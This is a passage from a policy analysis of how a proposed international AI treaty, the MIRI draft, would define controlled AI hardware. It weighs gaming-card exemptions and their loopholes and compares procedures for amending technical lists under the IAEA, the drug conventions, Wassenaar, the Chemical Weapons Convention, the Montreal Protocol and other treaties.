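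The range from 2028 to 2033 is wide, but a treaty meant to last for decades would have to work with either date. Once a gaming card matched an H100, seventeen gaming computers would make a covered cluster, or nine if the technical body had lowered the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. The commentary on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls on governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than 1 H100-equivalent. Today that excludes a buyer of two RTX 5090s, but it would include every purchase of a gaming card more powerful than an H100.

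The H100 is also only a unit of measurement, so an agency could keep gaming cards out by raising the number of H100-equivalents an individual may own. But that would allow individuals more computing power just as better algorithms made each unit of it more useful. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the need to exempt gaming cards would eventually conflict with the need to limit individuals' computing power.

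### Whether to exempt gaming cards

In his online reply about home computers, Scher said tentatively that desktop GPUs sold for AI work would become controlled AI chips, since many are within a factor of three of data-centre chips. He wrote that banning the most powerful consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by contrast, Onni Aarne and James Petrie argue that a treaty could probably exempt consumer GPUs if governments make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to prevent anyone from stockpiling them. They accept that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI, and may even be better value.

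Their case rests partly on the expectation that intelligence agencies and inspectors would notice if a state or a large company used consumer cards on a large scale. They observe that major companies don't do so now, even though the cards are good value. One reason is that Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software forbids most data-centre use. They also doubt that enough consumer GPUs exist for a serious stockpile. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. Ten million RTX 5060s would have the combined TPP of about 776,000 H100s, and no single buyer could collect more than a small part of them unnoticed.

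The argument is weaker for smaller quantities. A thousand RTX 5090s would cost about $2 million at launch prices and draw less than a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite images become a reliable guide. They could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. But gaming cards run at half speed in the more precise mode that developers generally prefer for training, and their connections to one another are slow, so two months or more is a better guess, which is still short enough to matter. The same cards would need at least 38 years to match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest in 2025.

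So the disagreement is largely about what the treaty is for. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful models, whose developers will always need far more hardware than anyone can quietly buy in shops. The MIRI draft would prohibit models that a determined group could train on gaming cards, so a treaty that adopts its training limit can't also exempt those cards unconditionally.

Aarne and Petrie also consider people who want a few cards for harmful purposes. Such people could run or adjust existing models, but would struggle to obtain the most powerful ones if developers kept them secure. This argument doesn't apply to powerful models that anyone can already download. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat. Even then, they doubt that controls on new cards would achieve much, because governments could not practically recall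 the cards people already own.

That last point is persuasive for the first years of a treaty, but it weakens as old cards wear out and new ones get faster. A government that waited for proof of danger would also have many more cards to deal with.

Scher and Thiergart warn that if people learned to pool gaming GPUs into an effective training run, inspectors would have a major problem, and solving it could require intruding into private homes. Cryptocurrency miners already pool computing power this way, although their work needs much less communication between machines than AI training does. Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice a large attempt. They also warn that some models already run on a laptop, so a treaty that restricted the use of small models might have to monitor laptops too, in which case it could not exempt consumer devices.

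### Exemptions and their loopholes

A marketing test exempts hardware that its manufacturer neither designs nor advertises for data centres. The test is easy to apply to a new product, and owners don't have to measure anything. But buyers can still put exempt hardware in data centres. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with coolers suited to servers and twice the original memory. The American ceiling limits this risk, but it covers more ordinary cards with each generation. A treaty could instead tie the ceiling to the speed of current gaming cards, though manufacturers would then influence the ceiling by what they chose to sell to gamers.

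BIS also had to decide how to treat controlled chips inside larger products. One company asked it to exempt computers that contained only one controlled chip, as long as nobody had put the chip there to avoid the licence requirement. BIS refused because it wanted to stop exporters from evading the controls by building chips into other equipment. A treaty that covered loose chips but exempted finished consumer products would encourage the same evasion. A company could buy gaming computers, remove the graphics cards and sell the rest.

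An ownership minimum would exempt anyone who owned less than a set amount, such as 2 H100-equivalents. This protects households whatever brand they buy, and the agency doesn't have to judge any product. People who wanted more could divide their hardware among relatives, employees or shell companies. Banking law addresses a similar problem by making it an offence to deliberately split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The MIRI draft similarly forbids Parties to break up or conceal clusters of chips to avoid the definition. Inspectors would still have to discover that the owners were connected.

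An agency could also set a minimum TPP for each chip and leave slower chips out of every total. A minimum of 1,000 would remove the PlayStation 5, the laptop and probably the Mac from the table above. This is the simplest way to deal with office buildings. But a manufacturer could then sell chips designed to have a TPP of 990. A thousand of them would be about as fast as 63 H100s, and none would count. The minimum would therefore need either a density test like the American one or a rule limiting it to consumer devices in ordinary use.

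Under a cluster-only rule, every duty in the treaty would apply only to chips that are in a covered cluster or on their way to one. Nobody would need approval to sell a single gaming card or a certificate to throw one away. This fits what Scher and colleagues at MIRI intend better than their own text does. But the agency would have no record of cards sold one at a time, so a buyer could gradually assemble a cluster before anyone knew. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk for data-centre chips, because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters. They can't expect the same of gaming cards, which sell by the million. It would be safer to keep the treaty's duties to track data-centre chips from the factory onwards, and to apply the cluster-only rule only to consumer devices.

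Named exemptions would give owners the most certainty. The agency could publish a list of exempt phones, consoles and laptops, and a customs officer could check a product against it in seconds. But each new product would have to wait for a decision, which would favour companies with staff to handle applications. Manufacturers also often sell products with different chips and amounts of memory under one name, so the list would have to specify the exact configuration.

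The definition would also have to make clear that exempt devices still count when someone collects them in bulk. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory completed a supercomputer that contained 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles. The lab chose the consoles because they were cheap for their speed. A treaty that exempted the console itself would miss such a machine.

Aarne and Petrie would rather make consumer chips less useful for AI. Modern consoles already make it difficult to run software that the manufacturer hasn't approved, and they suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking to encourage such limits. Nvidia has shown that it can slow some uses and not others. It made the Chinese version of the RTX 5090 slower at AI work but left its gaming speed almost unchanged.

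Limits enforced by software are less reliable. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card that was meant to be slow at mining cryptocurrency, and within weeks the company accidentally published software that removed the limit. By May 2022 miners could remove the limit from most later cards too. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can make a chip that runs finished models well but is useless for training, at least if a capable state is trying to get around the restriction.

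An appeal would let a manufacturer or owner ask the agency to rule that a particular product or installation falls outside the treaty. The MIRI draft lets the technical body permit certain kinds of training, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but it has no comparable procedure for hardware. The 25-day American procedure is a useful model because it has a deadline. The consequence of the agency missing the deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Companies could overwhelm a small agency with applications and wait if a missed deadline meant approval, but the agency could keep a product off the market by doing nothing if it meant refusal. A missed deadline could reasonably mean approval for a single consumer product and refusal for anything already installed in a large cluster.

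These remedies work better together, because some close loopholes that others leave open. A treaty could exempt personal use and retail stock, apply only the cluster rule to consumer devices, and count those devices in full whenever one owner gathers them to work together. An individual with a gaming card or a design studio with three Macs would then have no duties, as long as the memory test counted only high-bandwidth memory. The café's case would still have to be settled on appeal, and the agency would need some way to check what the café's computers did at night.

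## Choosing who may change the definition

Someone needs the authority to exempt a gaming café, lower a threshold or add a limit on memory. Three existing arrangements for changing technical lists offer some guidance, although none is a treaty on AI chips. The table compares them with the emergency procedure in the MIRI draft.

| Arrangement | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Evidence required | Result of a deadlock |
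|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency's list of bomb materials | Its staff or a member of its Board | 35 governments, by majority | None specified | The material stays off the list |
| UN drug conventions | A Party or the World Health Organization | 53 governments, by majority or two-thirds | A scientific assessment of abuse and harm | The schedules stay the same |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any participating government | All 42 participating governments | Shared criteria, which the governments apply themselves | The list stays the same, but each government can add its own controls |
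| MIRI draft, emergency change | The Director-General | The Director-General at first, then the United States and China together | A "security risk", which the draft doesn't define | The change lapses after thirty days |

### A council of selected states: the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its Statute names the materials that can fuel a bomb, mainly plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. As *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999) explains, the definition also includes "such other fissionable material" as the agency's Board of Governors may determine.

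The Board is a council of 35 governments. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects 22 of them for two-year terms, and the outgoing Board chooses the other 13, mostly from countries with advanced nuclear technology. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA General Conference* (1999) lists the 11 new members that the Conference elected that September. The Board can add a material by simple majority, though it usually tries to reach consensus.

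In 1999 the Board had to decide whether to use this power for neptunium and americium. Both metals form in nuclear reactors and can in principle fuel a bomb, but neither is on the Statute's list. The physicist David Albright warned that a state without nuclear weapons could accumulate significant quantities of both metals beyond the reach of inspectors, according to *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

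The Board decided in September 1999 not to add neptunium or americium. It judged that neptunium posed a much smaller risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. It approved a voluntary scheme for neptunium, in which the IAEA would exchange letters with the states concerned, ask for reports on stocks and exports, and check whether reprocessing plants were separating the metal.

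This was a sensible response to a small risk, and an AI agency could similarly collect voluntary reports on a new type of chip before deciding whether to cover it. But a voluntary scheme depends on states being willing to report, so it would not have worked against a government that wanted the material for a weapon.

Some Board members also had an interest in the outcome. According to WISE, stocks of separated neptunium and americium were growing because of interest in partitioning and transmutation, which extracts such metals from nuclear waste and converts them into less troublesome ones. France and Japan, which had large research programmes on this technique, were on the Board that year, as the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (1999) shows. So were India and Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This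 doesn't prove that self-interest decided the outcome, but a council for AI hardware would have the same difficulty, since the states that know most about chips also make or buy the most.

Adding neptunium to the definition would not have bound every state anyway, because under the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, an addition takes effect in a state only once that state accepts it. The IAEA (1999), in *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century*, counted 139 states with safeguards agreements in force, so the definition might have varied from country to country.

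The Board has a stronger power over lists of equipment. Inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme, which routine inspections had missed because they focused on the material that states declared. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states also report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Two annexes list the activities and equipment covered, and the Board can amend both on the advice of a working group of experts. An amendment takes effect four months later.

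As written, this procedure is close to what a treaty on AI hardware needs, because experts advise, governments decide and everyone knows when a change takes effect. But the Board doesn't appear to have amended either annex since 1997, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states, has revised its own equipment list many times. States were also slow to adopt the protocol. The IAEA reported that only eight had brought one into force by December 1999.

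Scher and colleagues refer to nuclear safeguards throughout their draft and write that their Executive Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". But the Board belongs to the IAEA, which is more than a decade older than the NPT. The Board has 35 members who can outvote one another, whereas the draft's Council would begin with two members, who would have to agree.

The comparison with the IAEA is even weaker for definitions. The properties of plutonium-239 don't change, so the Board could leave the nuclear list alone for decades without missing much, but a list of AI chips would be out of date within a year or two. The IAEA is good evidence that states will let a council hold the power to change a definition, but almost no evidence about a council that has to use that power regularly.

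The nuclear rules on small quantities are more directly useful. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state can ask the agency to exempt nuclear material up to certain limits, including gram quantities inside instruments. If the state later wants to store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the agency has to apply safeguards to it again. A treaty could likewise exempt gaming cards until someone installs them alongside data-centre chips. Only the state can ask for a nuclear exemption, though, so a company has to persuade its government first.

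The IAEA's staff have also changed how inspections work without changing any definition. In 2004 they began to describe a method of planning inspections around a country's whole nuclear programme. A decade later, they told the Board that the method created no new rights or obligations. An AI agency could similarly change which buildings it visited by revising its guidance on when chips are "co-located", so a council that controlled only the thresholds would have less control over inspections than it expected.

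### Scientists advise and governments vote: the drug conventions

The UN drug conventions give scientists a formal role that the IAEA's Statute doesn't. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 list controlled drugs in schedules, each with its own level of restriction. A Party or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General about a substance. A WHO committee of experts assesses how likely people are to abuse it, how much harm it does and whether it has medical uses. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then votes on the WHO's recommendation.

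The two conventions give the Commission different amounts of freedom. Under the 1961 convention, it can accept or reject the WHO's recommendation but can't replace it with one of its own, and a simple majority of those voting is enough. Under the 1971 convention, the WHO decides medical and scientific questions, but the Commission can also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. A decision needs two-thirds of all members, or 36 votes.

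The cannabis vote of December 2020 shows how much room this leaves for politics. In January 2019 the WHO made six recommendations on cannabis and related substances. The Commission postponed its vote twice and took almost two years to decide, longer than the first American definition of AI chips lasted. It then voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to accept one of the six and remove cannabis from Schedule IV, the category for drugs considered especially dangerous. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so most of the controls on it remained. Under the 1971 convention, the change would have needed 36 votes.

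One of the rejected recommendations resembles the exemptions that an AI treaty would need. The WHO proposed a footnote clarifying that preparations consisting mainly of cannabidiol, which doesn't cause a high, were exempt if they contained no more than 0.2 per cent of THC, which does. Six governments voted for it and 43 against. Some of the opponents agreed that cannabidiol should be free of controls but doubted the scientific basis for 0.2 per cent. An AI agency that proposed to exempt devices below a certain score could lose a vote the same way, even if most governments wanted an exemption.

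A later decision went much faster. In October 2024 the WHO's committee reviewed several nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids, and in March 2025 the Commission placed four of them in Schedule I. One of the four, N-desethyl isotonitazene, differs by a small group of atoms from isotonitazene, which the Commission had controlled in 2021. Underground chemists had done roughly what Nvidia did with the A800, though Nvidia's chip was legal. The Commission had to repeat the whole procedure for the new molecule.

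Some countries avoid this problem by defining a whole family of drugs. In January 2025 Britain banned nitazenes by describing their shared chemical structure, so the law also covers versions that nobody has made yet. A minimum threshold for chips has the same advantage over a list of products.

The WHO's advice can also restrain governments. China asked the Commission to control ketamine, but the WHO's experts had repeatedly advised against it because hospitals in poor countries depend on the drug as an anaesthetic. The Commission postponed the decision in 2015. A scientific panel could similarly protect ordinary users of gaming cards if a government wanted to restrict the cards for reasons that had little to do with AI.

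For AI hardware, the main strength of this arrangement is that a government that wants to ignore the evidence has to vote against a published assessment. But the arrangement would be harder to copy than it looks, because independent experts on the newest AI chips are scarce, while thousands of doctors and pharmacologists work for neither drug companies nor governments. Some of the evidence would also be secret, because it would come from intelligence agencies or unreleased products.

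### Everyone must agree: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest existing counterpart in subject matter, since its lists already cover computers and electronics. Its 42 participating governments agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to control, and each applies the controls through its own export laws. The arrangement, which is not a treaty, began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War. Scher and colleagues cite CoCom as a precedent for restricting chip exports. Russia takes part in Wassenaar, but China does not, nor does Taiwan, where most AI chips are made.

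Any participating government can propose a change. National experts discuss the proposals during the year, and an annual meeting, usually in December, adopts the ones nobody objects to. The criteria for adding an item include whether buyers can get it elsewhere and whether the experts can specify it clearly and objectively. Drafters of an AI treaty could usefully adopt the second criterion. The phrase "designed primarily for AI computations" would probably fail it.

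Consensus worked fairly well until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Since then, the participants have kept publishing revised lists, but most changes have been small, and proposals on newer technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools have stalled. Western officials and analysts largely blame Russia, but outsiders can't easily check this because the discussions are confidential.

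Governments that wanted these controls introduced them outside the Arrangement. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others adopted similar national rules. In September 2024 the United States did the same and made licensing easier for countries whose controls matched its own. A year later the European Commission updated the EU's list to include advanced computing chips.

The Wassenaar list also uses a measure of computer performance that suits AI badly. Adjusted Peak Performance counts arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers hardly use. An H100 can perform up to 67 trillion such operations per second. Nvidia's later B300 is much faster at AI work but performs only about 1.3 trillion, because Nvidia gave up 64-bit speed to make room for shorter formats. By this measure the newer chip looks about fifty times slower. The measure predates the deadlock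 that began in 2022, so the deadlock is not the only cause of the problem. But a body that needs 42 governments to agree will struggle to replace the measure.

The Arrangement has survived its deadlock because each government can act alone. The same freedom would do more harm to an AI treaty, because inspectors need one definition that applies in every country they visit. If the United States and China each used its own definition, each could declare the other in violation.

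### Two governments with a veto: the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives power over definitions to an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add more. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is more flexible when fewer states have to approve a change.

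Under the ordinary procedure, the Director-General proposes a new technical definition and either Council member can veto it. Article XIV implies that the change stands if neither does. Under the emergency procedure, if inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Because one government's failure to respond would end an emergency change but not an ordinary one, a careful Director-General would start both procedures on the same day.

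The draft doesn't require the Director-General to publish any evidence. Under Article XIII the technical body can test models from declared training runs and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revision. The United States and China receive all of the technical body's information. Other Parties may receive a summary of the test results, so they could be bound by a new threshold without seeing the case for it.

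### One emergency change, day by day

Suppose the technical body's tests reveal a new training method that makes small clusters twice as useful. The Director-General cuts the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, the lower figure that Scher and colleagues suggest. A university in a country outside the Council has 12 H100s in one room, with a combined TPP of 189,888, which is under the old limit of 253,184 but over the new one of 126,592.

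| Day | Cluster limit | What happens to the university |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, then 8 | Its 12 chips become a covered cluster as soon as the Director-General acts |
| 1–13 | 8 | Its government has to declare the room and accept monitoring there, and may not break up the cluster to get below the limit |
| 14 | 8 | The chips can move to a monitored data centre, if the government gave notice on day 0 and the technical body approved |
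| 30 | 8 | The emergency change ends unless both the United States and China have approved it |
| 31 | 16 | Without both approvals, the old limit returns and the 12 chips are no longer a covered cluster |
| 45 | 16 | The chips can return to the university, if the government gave notice on day 31 and the technical body approved |

The thirty days fit badly with the draft's other deadlines. Article V gives states 120 days to bring covered clusters into declared facilities, but that period begins when the treaty enters into force. If the treaty were several years old, the university would have no time to adjust. If the technical body allowed a fresh 120 days, the emergency change would expire 90 days before the university had to comply. Governments also have up to 90 days to update their registers of clusters, so the university's chips might never be registered.

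If the governments deadlock, the old definition returns, even if both think it is too weak. If the United States wanted a limit of 8 chips and China wanted 10, the limit would return to 16 on day 31. This is partly meant to protect the university from an unnecessary rule. Scher and colleagues want a careful review because overzealous officials could otherwise impose restrictions that inconvenience people for little benefit. But returning to the old limit would also let anyone use the new method on 16 chips again.

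The draft is unclear about whether the thirty days are a minimum, a maximum or both. A Council member might claim that its general veto over the technical body lets it cancel an emergency change on day 2. The Director-General might claim that nothing prevents a second emergency change on day 31, and then a third, in which case a temporary limit could last for years without approval. Adding a sentence on each point would settle this.

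There might also be no Director-General to use the emergency power, because the Council appoints one by consensus and the United States and China could disagree about a successor. The draft doesn't provide for an acting head. A Director-General who hoped for a second term would need both governments' support, and might hesitate to use the power against either's interests.

None of the fifteen articles, including Article III on governance, gives hardware owners notice of a change or a way to appeal it. Only Parties can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. It gives another Party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, which suits an accusation of cheating but not a complaint about the technical body. If the dispute continues, it goes to the Council, whose members may have approved the change.

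AI researchers get better treatment than hardware owners. Article IX requires each Party to have a national agency that tells researchers which work is restricted, and Article VIII lets researchers and organisations ask the technical body to clarify or modify the boundaries. Drafters could easily extend both provisions to hardware. National law might also help some owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips through eminent domain, under which the government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

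### The earlier draft's council of fifteen

The web version of the draft, on If Anyone Builds It, has the same thirty-day rule but a different council. Its International Superintelligence Agency has a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by all the Parties. If the Executive Council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so as few as six votes could keep an emergency change in force over the objections of both the United States and China.

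Requiring unanimity can make the definition much harder to change as membership grows. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a given change and decides independently of the others. Two governments would both agree 81 per cent of the time, five would all agree 59 per cent of the time, and fifteen only 21 per cent. All 42 participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement would agree about 1 per cent of the time. A majority of the fifteen would almost always support the change. Real governments bargain and influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but each new member of the later draft's Council would add another veto.

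The web version also gives ordinary states more influence. A Conference of the Parties, where each state has one vote, revises the annexes on the Council's recommendation. All Parties fund the agency, on a scale based on their UN contributions, whereas in the later draft only the Council's members would fund the technical body. The web version lets Parties appeal if the agency takes too long to review a training run, though it has no similar appeal for hardware.

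The web version isn't entirely clear about who would define an AI chip. The definition is supposed to go in an annex, which the Conference revises, but Article XIV lets the agency's staff change "specific definitions" with a majority vote of the Council. A manufacturer that disliked a new definition could argue that the Conference should have approved it.

The earlier council is therefore less likely to become paralysed, but the United States and China are also less likely to accept it, because fourteen other governments could change the rules for either country's data centres. The later version prevents this, but it makes every lasting change depend on relations between the two countries whose hardware matters most. It also lets each of them veto any tightening of the limits on its own chips, which is a more direct form of capture than lobbying by chipmakers.

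### Combining the procedures

Of these procedures, only the Director-General's emergency power can change a limit immediately. But most changes are less urgent, and the five months that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs needed for the nitazenes would probably be fast enough for them, though the two years it spent on cannabis would be too slow.

A treaty could keep the emergency power and add the drug conventions' requirement for a scientific assessment. The Director-General would act on day 0, and an independent panel would publish its findings by day 20, leaving out anything secret. The Council would then have ten days to accept or reject the change. A government could still veto it, but the panel's evidence would already be public. Twenty days is much shorter than a WHO review, so the panel's staff would need to follow the technology continuously. They would also need to have no financial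 ties to chipmakers.

Drafters could also soften the effect of a deadlock. If the Council had not decided by day 30, the old limit could return for existing owners while the new one still applied to anyone assembling a cluster. The university would keep its 12 chips without new duties, but a company could not build an undeclared cluster of 16 while the two governments argued. This interim rule would need to expire, perhaps after a year, or the Director-General could in effect make law whenever the Council was divided.

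The United States and China might reject even that, since it would let a limit continue for months without their consent. They would have less reason to object if the interim rule could only slow the growth of small clusters and never affected the large data centres they already had to declare.

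## Choosing how a change becomes binding

Once a council has approved a new definition of AI hardware, the treaty has to settle which states the definition binds and from what date. Suppose the council lowers the threshold for a covered cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. If the treaty requires ratification, each government must accept the new threshold through its own constitutional process, and the threshold stays at 16 in any country that doesn't. Under tacit acceptance, the new threshold takes effect after a deadline unless enough governments object. The treaty could also let a majority bind everyone, including the governments that voted no. Or it could let a government opt out by objecting in time, which would keep its threshold at 16 while the rest move to 8.

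Most treaties with technical lists combine these methods. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lets two governments decide for all the others.

### Two procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a hard procedure for changing the convention's main text and an easier one for changing its annexes. The US government's website on the convention reproduces the article as *Article XV Amendments*.

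Any Party can propose an amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a special conference considers it if at least a third of the Parties support this within 30 days. A majority of all Parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against. It binds all Parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it. The convention has 193 Parties, so at least 97 would have to ratify, and a state could stall the amendment by voting for it and then not ratifying it. De Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, examined the same rule in a draft of the convention and concluded that it made amendment virtually impossible.

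The easier procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes. It also covers every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules. It has six steps:

1. A Party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that implements the convention. The Director-General passes it on to all Parties.
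2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the convention.
3. Within 90 days, the Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, recommends that the Parties adopt or reject the proposal.
4. The Parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If even one Party objects, the annual Conference of all Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, but two-thirds of those voting are enough.
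6. An approved change binds every Party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

As the OPCW applied them in 2018, the Director-General's 60 days and the Council's 90 days run at the same time, so an unopposed change takes at most about 360 days.

One state can force a vote under this procedure, but it can't veto the change or opt out of it. De Guttry noted that this departs from the classical principle that a treaty changes only with the consent of all its Parties, though he thought the right to withdraw partly made up for it. Governments became more cautious before they signed. The draft he studied brought changes into force after 60 days, compared with 180 in the signed treaty, and had not yet settled how many objections would force a vote.

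They also kept some parts of the annexes out of the easier procedure: certain rules on confidential information and the rules on challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice because another Party suspects a violation. A treaty on AI hardware could similarly let its agency update the definition of an AI chip but not the rules for searching undeclared buildings or the exclusion for personal devices.

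### The nerve agents added in 2019

Nobody used the easier procedure to change the schedules for more than twenty years after the convention took effect in April 1997. In 2011, the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into reports of a new family of Soviet nerve agents, the Novichoks, but found nothing to confirm them, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). The Salisbury attack followed in March 2018.

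In April, Guatemala asked whether the attack might require a change to the schedules, and Russia urged the Director-General to draft one. Neither request started the procedure, because only a Party can make a formal proposal. Kelle thinks the two countries hadn't fully appreciated this. Half a year passed before the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most restricted list. The MIRI draft avoids such a delay by letting the Director-General propose changes.

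The three governments submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Director-General issued an evaluation 59 days later, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, day 90. Russia distanced itself from the Council's consensus but didn't block it.

Russia had meanwhile proposed its own package of five additions. The Council voted it down in February, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the approval of the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. These objections sent both proposals to the Conference, which would not meet until November. Russia revised its package before then, and on 27 November the Conference adopted the two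 proposals together by consensus.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the Western proposal. If nobody had objected, they could have been in force by about 11 October 2019, so the objections delayed them by about eight months. Russia also gained by objecting, because its own additions, which the Council had rejected, went onto the list too. A government that wanted a concession on AI chips could likewise use an objection to bargain, even if it expected to lose the vote.

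The delay did little harm, because the convention already prohibited these agents as weapons. A similar delay would do more harm under a treaty on AI hardware. Nvidia released a slower gaming card ten weeks after the October 2023 export rule, so in 600 days a manufacturer could design a chip to fall outside a definition and sell it in large numbers.

The two families cover many related molecules, including variants with carbon chains of up to ten atoms. But the agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, was not on any schedule. According to Kelle, it combined features of several chemicals the Parties had just added. An AI treaty with a minimum threshold would not have to list each new chip, so it would need its amendment procedure mainly to change the threshold or the measure used.

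The convention set no deadline for laboratories already working with the newly listed chemicals for permitted purposes, such as research on protection. OPCW staff set one in the *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). If an undeclared laboratory meant to continue such work in 2021, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020, almost four months after the listings took effect. A declared laboratory that needed to update its details could keep working until the same date. The ordinary rule requires 180 days' notice before such changes. Applied strictly, it would have stopped work for half a year.

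This was a reasonable solution, but staff devised it after governments had approved the change. The owner of a computer cluster could go out of business if required to switch the machines off for six months instead of filing a declaration by October. A treaty on AI hardware should therefore state in its text which of these a change requires.

### Tighter limits and new substances under the Montreal Protocol

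The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has different procedures for tightening limits and for adding substances. The Parties can tighten the limits on a listed substance through an "adjustment". They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. An adjustment binds every Party six months after official notification, including those that voted against it. In practice, the Parties have added substances by formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

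The pesticide methyl bromide went through both procedures. The Parties added it by an amendment in November 1992, which entered into force in June 1994 after twenty ratifications. In 1997 they adjusted the Protocol to make developed countries stop producing and consuming it by 2005. That change needed no ratification, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

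Amendments can take much longer to bind the countries that matter most. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The amendment entered into force in January 2019, but the United States didn't ratify it until October 2022.

Under the Montreal approach, a lower threshold for AI hardware would bind all parties quickly, but covering a new type of device would require ratification. A legislature ratifying the treaty would therefore know which kinds of hardware the agency could regulate. The two kinds of change are harder to separate for chips, however, because a lower cluster threshold brings in owners who had no duties before, whereas a stricter limit on methyl bromide mostly affected companies that already made or used it. The fast procedure would be acceptable only within limits set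 by the treaty's main text.

The Protocol also offers a precedent for weighting votes. Under its original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment had to account for at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A treaty on AI hardware could apply the same rule to computing capacity. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI chips, so it could block any change on its own.

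### Expert advice and five objections: the plastic explosives convention

In 1991, after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, governments agreed that manufacturers must add a chemical to plastic explosives to make them easier to detect. The resulting convention has a Technical Annex that lists these chemicals and describes the explosives covered. A commission of 15 to 19 experts recommends changes to the annex and submits them to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

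The Parties have 90 days to comment on a proposed change. The commission considers their comments and reports back to the Council, which can put the change to the Parties for adoption. The Parties then have another 90 days to object. If fewer than five do, the change takes effect 180 days later for every Party that hasn't objected. Parties that objected can accept it later. If there are five or more objections, the proposal goes back to the experts, and the Council can call a conference of all Parties.

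The fixed periods add up to 360 days, about the same as for an unopposed change to the chemical schedules, though the experts and the Council need time on top of that. The main advantage is that governments can point out a technical mistake before anyone has to vote. A single government also can't hold up the rest. Under this rule, the Russian and Burundian objections in 2019 would have been three too few to stop a change.

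The convention gave states three years after joining to deal with existing unmarked civilian explosives, and fifteen years for most military and police stocks. Periods that long would defeat the purpose of an AI hardware treaty. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips would be 27 times as useful after three years, although progress would probably be slower under a treaty that restricted research.

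### Opting out and leaving: the whaling convention

Under the 1946 whaling convention, the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits with three-quarters of the votes cast. A change takes effect 90 days after governments are notified, or later if any of them objects, and it doesn't bind those that object.

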